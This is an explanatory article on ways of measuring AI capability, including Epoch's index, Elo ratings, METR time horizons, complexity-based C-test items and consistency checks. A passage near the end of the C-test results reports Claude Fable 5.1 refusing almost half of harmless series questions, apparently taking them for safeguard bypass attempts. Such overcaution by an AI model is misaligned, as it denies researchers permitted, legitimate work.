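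The newest benchmarks often fail this condition because no model does well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest ones, since most of the scores were on the flat part of the curve. If every model scores zero, the results set only a lower limit on the difficulty. An item that nobody has solved therefore has no estimated difficulty, unless its author can determine the difficulty some other way before anyone tries it.

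Perfect scores cause the same problem at the other end, because the formula would put a model with 100% infinitely far above the test. Epoch AI's method can't handle exact zeros and ones, so it counts 100% as 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.21, that puts a model about 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99.99% would put it about 44 points above. The model's other results limit the effect, so the whole index moves much less than this. The choice still matters, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within days of the new method's publication.

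Errors in an answer key distort the scale in the opposite direction by lowering the best systems' scores. If these errors limit scores to 90% and the slope is 1, the formula places even a system that knows everything only 2.2 units above the test.

### Uneven abilities and arbitrary units

Describing each model by a single capability is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues admit, but it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern, however. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension besides general capability. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with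 weak vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for some subjects, and two models can rank differently in a subject than they do overall. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The overall score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

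Even with perfect data on one ability, the units would have no natural meaning. Epoch AI says that a single score is an abstract number, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes this kind of claim. He argues that measuring how much a new model improves on earlier ones requires a scale on which every unit means the same improvement, as every degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. He says no measure of AI capability has this property.

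The formula itself shows why. Call *e^C* a model's strength, *S*, and *e^D* a test's toughness, *T*. The logistic curve then becomes:

score = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*S*)^*a*)

This version predicts the same scores as before, but it makes model B about 55 times (*e*⁴) as strong as model A instead of 4 units ahead. No test result could show which version is right. In the same way, a steady rise of 14 points a year on the index would be exponential growth in strength. We can use the scale to tell which of two models is ahead and to predict their scores on a new test, but not to determine whether progress is really linear or exponential.

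### Ratings from direct contests

An Elo rating comes from games between players, not from tests. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system for chess. A player with rating *R*₁ who meets a player with rating *R*₂ has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of:

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

This is the same logistic curve, with the opponent in place of the test. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and both ratings change more when the result is unexpected.

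Machines can extend this scale without human opponents. Suppose a chess program is 400 points above the best person, a second program is 400 above the first, and a third is 400 above the second. The third program is then 1,200 points above the best person, who could expect to score about one point in a thousand games against it. The person doesn't have to play those games, because each program needs only an opponent near its own strength, just as each test in a chain needs models that score well inside its range. The rules of chess decide who won, so nobody has to write an answer key.

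Only contests with such rules have that last advantage. In WebDev Arena, which ranks models by Elo-style ratings, people compare websites built by two models and vote for the better one. The models compete only against each other, but the human judges may be unable to tell which of two excellent websites is better. Epoch AI leaves WebDev Arena out of its index, though for the more practical reason that its method requires scores between 0 and 1.

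Contests can also have a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game, and a far more capable machine could do no better against them. Because a rating is one number, it can't represent players who beat each other in a circle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three may end up with the same rating, which doesn't help predict the games between them.

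### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that needs little explanation: human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve on which success becomes less likely as the logarithm of the human time grows:

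probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*)

Here *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's horizon. METR also calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter. With a slope of 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Both horizons are measured in the time a person would need, and the model itself usually works several times faster.

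GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached about 4.9 hours, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 10.4, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks later and reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its range as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months, as METR's chart had suggested.

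The range is so wide because METR had few tasks that long, and it often had to guess the human time for those instead of measuring it. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do. With so little data on the longest tasks, technical choices affect the results more. METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

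Adding longer tasks is expensive. If three experts each spent 160 hours on a task and charged $100 an hour, timing it would cost $48,000. METR still extended its suite in November 2026, with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer ones, with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, so a single horizon for all kinds of work would hide a large difference between those tasks and open-ended ones.

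The general trend in time horizons is more robust than the estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people who had tried a task and failed, because averaging only the successful times makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

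Multiplying the time by the same factor also need not raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hours, though familiar, don't give Lewis the evenly spaced scale he asks for.

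Converting the Epoch index into hours gives an estimate of the time horizon without the cost of running long tasks. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, or 4.8 doublings, which would give it a horizon of about 64 hours, but this extrapolates far beyond the data behind the relation. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows that a horizon measured on one kind of work can't be applied to another. It doesn't prove that either scale is wrong about the tasks it covers, because the companies' tasks are messier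 than METR's and some may be impossible.

The time horizon has a more basic limit for superhuman systems. It rates tasks by how long they take people, so a task that no person can finish has no place on the scale, and a model that solved it would get no credit. Even a very long task can be one that a person could finish with enough patience.

### Rating what each item requires

All these scales infer difficulty from results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate each item's demands directly. Their 18 scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention, modelling other minds and knowledge of particular fields. Each scale runs from 0, for an item that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above, with a description and examples for every level. They then used a language model to rate about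 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

An item asking for the definition of a positive externality would get a moderate rating for knowledge of social science and a low one for reasoning. Continuing the series 32, 34, 16, 38, 8, 42 would need almost no knowledge but a fair amount of reasoning. If a model solves the first item and fails the second, the ratings suggest weak reasoning as an explanation, whereas a total score would show only one mistake.

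The researchers gave the items to 15 language models and plotted each model's success against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as *C* equals *D* at 50% in the logistic model. This gives each model a profile of abilities instead of one number. Using the ratings, the researchers could also predict whether a model would solve a new item, even if the prediction method had not been given that kind of task before.

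Unlike linking, these scales give each item a rating that doesn't change when a new model takes the test, and they can rate items that every model has failed. But the rating is a judgement, so it can be wrong. If a model finds a shortcut, the item will be easier for it than the rating implies, as Raven's matrices are for someone who picks the option that looks most like the others. The top level also covers everything from 5 upwards, so to separate two superhuman systems, someone would have to describe levels of reasoning beyond those of any person and find items that require them.

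## Writing questions that no person can answer

An item for a superhuman system needs a right answer and a known difficulty, even if no person can solve it. An examiner can know the answer without being able to solve the item, because many answers are much easier to check than to find. Knowing the difficulty is harder before anyone has found a solution.

### Checking without solving

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer takes a single multiplication, 83 × 97. With larger numbers, finding the primes takes enormously more work than checking them. An examiner can multiply two secret primes of 300 digits each and ask for the factors of the product. The examiner already knows the answer, but nobody else today could work it out.

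An examiner can set a problem that nobody has solved, provided that a computer can check the solution, because a program can check a solution without being able to find one. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was such a problem until November 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had found a proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, so someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* a day after its release.

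The proof can be marked as a pass, but it can't be given a score for difficulty. People had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so it was clearly very hard for them, but nobody can say whether it was twice or ten times as hard as some other open problem. Hernández-Orallo (2026) points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* that proofs can be clearly verified, but the scale of difficulty remains unknown until someone finds a solution. By then the problem has lost most of its value as a test item, because later models can learn the published proof. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

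### Difficulty in bits

An examiner can start from a rule and show the test-taker only what the rule produces. The test-taker has to work back to the rule, as in the number series of an IQ test. The examiner knows the answer from the start and can estimate the difficulty from the rule, so they can grade the item before anyone solves it.

One such estimate uses the length of a description. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare a string of a trillion zeros, which a very short program can print, with a long irregular string, which usually has no such program. The length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. No method can calculate it for every string, because there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will ever print the string.

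A variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, known as Kt, also counts running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

The program here is whichever one gives the lowest total. Suppose that the best program is a 20-bit hint that leads to the answer after 1,024 steps. Its cost is:

20 + log₂(1,024) = 20 + 10 = 30 bits

The sum reflects how much work a blind search takes. There are 2²⁰ possible 20-bit hints, about a million, and running each for 1,024 steps takes 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. Every extra bit doubles the work, whether it comes from a longer hint or a longer run. For a 10-bit hint that needs about a million steps, the sum is therefore also 30 bits.

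Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. If a program is found that produces the string, and its length plus the logarithm of its running time is 30 bits, only a limited number of programs could have a lower total. Each of them would have to finish within a limited number of steps, so an examiner could in principle try them all.

Description length also helps to decide which answer is right. Legg and Hutter consider the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious next number is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Test-makers accept 10 because its rule is simpler. This method only works if the best rule is clearly simpler than every rival.

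### From letter series to every possible task

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to measure difficulty in the C-test, their 1998 test of series completion. Each item was a series of letters generated by a program in a minimal computer language. They rejected any series that also fit a second rule that was almost as simple but gave a different next letter. For example, they would not use a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, but d if the rule is to write one a and then two of each later letter.

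*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports that people solved few series above a difficulty of about 8. The examiners calculated difficulty from the programs that generate the series, not from people's results, so they could have written series that nobody would solve. But the programs used a minimal language that contained no knowledge of the world. A program for the kings and queens of England would have to spell out every name, so a series that many British schoolchildren could continue would count as extremely hard.

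*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions another criticism of the C-test, that it is static because the test-taker's actions don't change anything. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also covers interactive tasks, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice a bias and change its guesses.

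They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in simple ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the best action given what it has seen, gets the highest score. The scale therefore extends far beyond people without needing a sample of people to set its norms.

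However, nobody can calculate a score on Legg and Hutter's measure. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation, and Legg and Hutter themselves say they offer a definition, not a practical test.

The weights are also a problem for measuring superhuman systems. Improving from 0.5 to 0.6 in a 10-bit environment adds about 0.0001 to an agent's score. Going from complete failure to complete success in a 30-bit environment adds about 0.000000001, or 100,000 times less. Complex environments outnumber simple ones, but Hernández-Orallo shows that easy problems still get more weight overall. He would give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones.

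The score also depends on the reference machine, the computer whose programs define complexity. Changing the machine can raise an environment's complexity by as many bits as it takes to translate between the two machines. If the translation takes 10 bits, an environment's complexity could rise from 10 bits to 20, which would reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. Hernández-Orallo concludes that a suitable choice of machine could produce almost any measure of performance.

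Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple reference machine and using them as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent got higher scores. They acknowledge the worry about the reference machine and are somewhat reassured that the first one they tried worked, though they tried no others.

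Another project aimed at a test for people, animals and machines of any speed. According to the forum post *AIXI-style IQ tests*, the test would begin with simple environments, move to harder ones as the subject succeeded, and leave out environments in which one mistake makes all later actions pointless. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a first prototype, in which people and simple learning programs did the same exercises. People did not clearly do better than the programs, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. They mention possible reasons, including that its patterns were too simple and that it did not yet adapt to the subject.

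### C-test ONE, step by step

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published C-test ONE, a new version of the C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine. Its programs are phrases in ordinary English or computer-style shorthand, and a phrase counts for more bits the less predictable the model finds it. A phrase to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts for 10 bits. The number of steps is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes to reach the answer. Common knowledge now takes few bits to express, so a series of English kings is an easy item.

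One item shows how the test works. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash received a theme, the star levels of the Michelin restaurant guide, and a target number of facts and operations for the rule to combine. It wrote a rule that takes terms in turn from the star levels, the basic tastes and the days of the week:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Stars | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 1 star | 2 stars |
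| Taste | sweet | sour | salty | bitter | ? |
| Day | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | ? |

A test-taker sees the 13 terms as a single line, one round after another, and has to continue it.

Validation checks that the rule determines every term. Gemini followed the rule from scratch several times and produced the same 70 terms each time. If the runs had disagreed too often, Hernández-Orallo's software would have discarded the item.

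The software then looked for rivals, which are rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. A rival disqualifies an item if it is no longer than the intended rule plus the shortest possible exception clause. The intended rule took 131.5 bits and the clause 20.6, so the limit was 152.1 bits. With only five terms visible, the rule "repeat these five terms" took 138.9 bits, short enough to disqualify the item. With 13 terms visible, the shortest rival took 165 bits, so the item passed.

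For certification, a small model had to continue the series. Qwen3-14B, an open model that can run on a modest graphics card, failed without help. It went back to "sweet" after "bitter", because the visible terms include only four tastes. The hint "basic tastes" made no difference, but "5 basic tastes" led it to umami and the correct continuation. Given the visible terms, that hint cost 31.6 bits, and the model wrote 1,184 tokens, so the item's difficulty was:

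31.6 + log₂(1,184) ≈ 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits

Qwen3-14B thus helped measure an item that it couldn't solve alone. In the final step, evaluation, 12 other models received the same 13 terms without the hint and had to give the next five. An attempt counted only if all five were right. Each model had three attempts, and 14 of the 36 succeeded. The most common mistake was to return to "sweet", as Qwen3-14B had done.

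### Results from twelve models

Hernández-Orallo's software generated 151 items. Of these, 107 passed validation, 71 had no serious rival, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. The models tested ranged from two small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best.

| Difficulty | Items | Success, all 12 models | Success, six strongest |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
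| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success rate was −0.79, so models tended to succeed less often on harder items. Each model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten models that also appear on Epoch AI's index, the rank correlation between ability and index score was 0.76. The C-test therefore ranks models much as dozens of ordinary benchmarks do, although its difficulty values come from the items rather than from the models' results.

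The range from 190 to 380 bits matters most for measuring stronger systems. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo describes this range as sparse, with only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, but with so few items its true rate could be from 3% to 56%. The range may be narrower for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which he didn't test.

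One of the hard items, at 303 bits, begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours are the snooker balls in order of value, but each number takes six steps. Brown is the fourth term and worth 4 points. Multiplying these gives 16, squaring that gives 256, and adding the digits gives 13. Adding the term's position, 4, gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. The last step halves the number if it is even, so 71 stays the same. No model continued the series correctly in 36 attempts, even with 60 terms to study. Most got the colours right and every number wrong. Qwen3-14B succeeded only when it was given the complete rule.

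An examiner can be weaker than the test-taker, but not by any amount. Hernández-Orallo repeated the certification with two other small models:

| | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-8B |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Items without a serious rival | 71 | 80 | 76 |
| Certified items | 51 | 38 | 32 |
| Hardest certified item | 380 bits | 187 bits | 190 bits |
| Difficulty at which GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one third | 190 bits | 178 bits | 283 bits |

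Qwen3-8B could not follow the more complicated rules even when given them in full. Its hardest item is well below the level at which GPT-5.6 Sol would usually fail, so a test based on it could not challenge that model. The 12 test-takers ranked in nearly the same order with all three small models, which is some reassurance about the choice of reference machine.

Some results for Claude models include replies from other models. Claude Fable 5.1 at first refused to answer in almost half of its attempts, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the cryptic series as efforts to bypass its safeguards. Hernández-Orallo then used a version that passes refused questions to another model, so about two fifths of the replies counted as Claude Fable 5.1's probably came from that model.

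### Weak points of the scale

The difficulty assigned to an item is only an upper bound, because the software tries a limited number of hints and one that takes fewer bits may exist. In one item, the rule reverses the names of the months, keeps three letters and adds a number, giving yra1, yra2, hcr3. The hint "Month names reversed" certified this item at 39.5 bits. The software never tried "Months spelled backwards", which takes 37.2 bits and would quite possibly have worked.

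The difficulty estimates have larger errors for the hardest items. Two of the ten hardest have rules that spell out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved one of them on 61% of attempts and the other on 78%, despite official difficulties of around 240 bits. More searching had already lowered both difficulty estimates, and Hernández-Orallo thinks they are probably still too high.

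A system's score in bits also doesn't measure the work it did. Claude Sonnet 5 solved a 201-bit item on all three attempts. A blind search of that size would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which no computer could perform, so the model must have used a more efficient method. The item may also have been easier to answer than its rule was to find, because the visible terms contained a repeating block from which a test-taker could copy the next five. Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale, on which 200 is meaningfully twice 100. As evidence, he shows that the abilities based on the three small models are roughly proportional to one another. This supports a common zero point, but it doesn't show that a system with twice as many bits is twice as able in any other respect.

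The number of characters in the original rule is a much cruder measure than Kt, but so far it predicts success nearly as well. Its rank correlation with success was −0.68, compared with −0.79 for Kt and −0.78 for a version of Kt that leaves out running time and counts only the hint. Kt has a clearer advantage on the harder half of the items, which matter most. There, its correlation with the success of the six strongest models was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the rule. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more in tasks that require longer reasoning.

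The search also missed some rivals. After the evaluation, Hernández-Orallo found that 3 of the 51 certified items had a simpler reading. One began like "Mary had a little lamb", and the models continued the nursery rhyme. Another used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, but all the visible numbers were below 10, so their last digits were the same as the numbers themselves. Without the three faulty items, the correlation between difficulty and success strengthens to −0.84.

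The test covers a narrow range of abilities. All its items are sequences, mostly in English and based on Western culture, and a system could score very well on them while having no lasting memory. Hernández-Orallo proposes games as a next step, with difficulty based on the shortest good strategy. In ARC-AGI-3, the difficulty of the games is based on human results instead. He also didn't test the items on people. The snooker series is probably too hard for almost anyone, but the study doesn't show that, so a high score ranks a model above other models but doesn't show that it is superhuman.

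### Tests that an AI writes for people

The 2026 essay *Measuring ASI* proposes testing a machine by having it write a test for people. People have always written tests for children, animals and machines, so a machine far more intelligent than people should be able to write one for them. Experts must be unable to answer its questions, even with search engines and other AI models. The machine must have the answers, and once it reveals them, people must be able to verify and easily understand them. According to the essay, any system that can do this is obviously a superintelligence.

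An ordinary laptop can meet these conditions. A hash function scrambles any text or number into a code of fixed length. Computing the code takes a fraction of a second, but if the hash function is good, nobody knows a practical way to recover the original from the code. A laptop could pick a random 40-digit number, publish its hash and ask people to find the number. They would fail, though they could check the answer instantly once they saw it. This would show only that the laptop can hide a number it picked. Multiplying two large primes and asking people to find them from the product would work just as well.

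The essay's fourth condition, added in February 2026, closed this loophole by requiring that the AI be able to solve its own test without the answer key. A reader suggested that a different AI, or a new copy of the same one, should have to solve it. Either rule excludes the hash question, because a machine that doesn't know the number is no better at finding it than anyone else.

Hashes are a problem for C-test ONE as well. A rule such as "the first digits of the hash of each number" takes few bits to describe, so the item would count as easy, but the series looks random and no test-taker could work out the rule. For now, certification excludes such items because it relies on a small language model without a calculator or code, which can't compute the hash even when given the rule. A more powerful certifier might let them through. Hernández-Orallo suggests checking whether the rule can be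 described in fewer bits once the series is known, since a random-looking series offers no clues to the rule.

The essay reports trying the original idea on two models, and both attempts depended on secrets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a 20-word sentence about AI that it had already composed. The initials had to spell part of a Turing quotation, the Scrabble value had to be 204, and the computer codes of all the letters and spaces had to add up to 14,048. The model's own answer fails the last condition because it counted the capital M at the start as lowercase. The correct sum is 14,016. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly shared a hidden rule. When it tried to state the rule, the first word didn't fit, and the model admitted that it couldn't serve as its own answer key.

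Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote that it couldn't solve the Riemann hypothesis. Nine months later, a newer Claude solved it with Alpöge. That proof meets most of the essay's conditions, and it involved no secret answer. But a person posed the question in 1859, and the proof, at 17 million lines, is easy for a computer to verify but not for people to understand.

If the essay's first condition lets experts use other AI models, a system can fail the test just because a competitor releases an equally good one. It also takes time to show that people can't answer a question. A new problem that experts fail to solve in a week is much weaker evidence than one they failed to solve for 167 years. The author accepts that the test is hard to run on a large scale, and intends it to show what success would look like. Like an open problem in mathematics, the test can show that a system has passed, but not how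 far above people it is.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Some questions have answers that no person knows or can check. No one can yet verify a forecast for 2035, and even the best chess players may be unable to say whether a superhuman engine has judged a position correctly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking for contradictions between a model's answers. When two answers contradict each other, the examiner knows that at least one is wrong, though not necessarily which.

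Researchers checked whether AI systems gave consistent answers in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. An AI judge refused bail to a defendant but granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

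A contradiction can also show the minimum size of a model's error. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a law will pass and, when asked separately, a 50% probability that it won't. These add up to 110% instead of 100%, so at least one answer must be off by 5 percentage points or more, whatever the true probability is.

These checks set a minimum on a model's errors but no maximum. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will never fail the law example, but is useless. A contradiction also doesn't rule out superhuman ability. A chess engine that misjudges one of two equivalent positions may still beat every human player, because humans would make far more mistakes.
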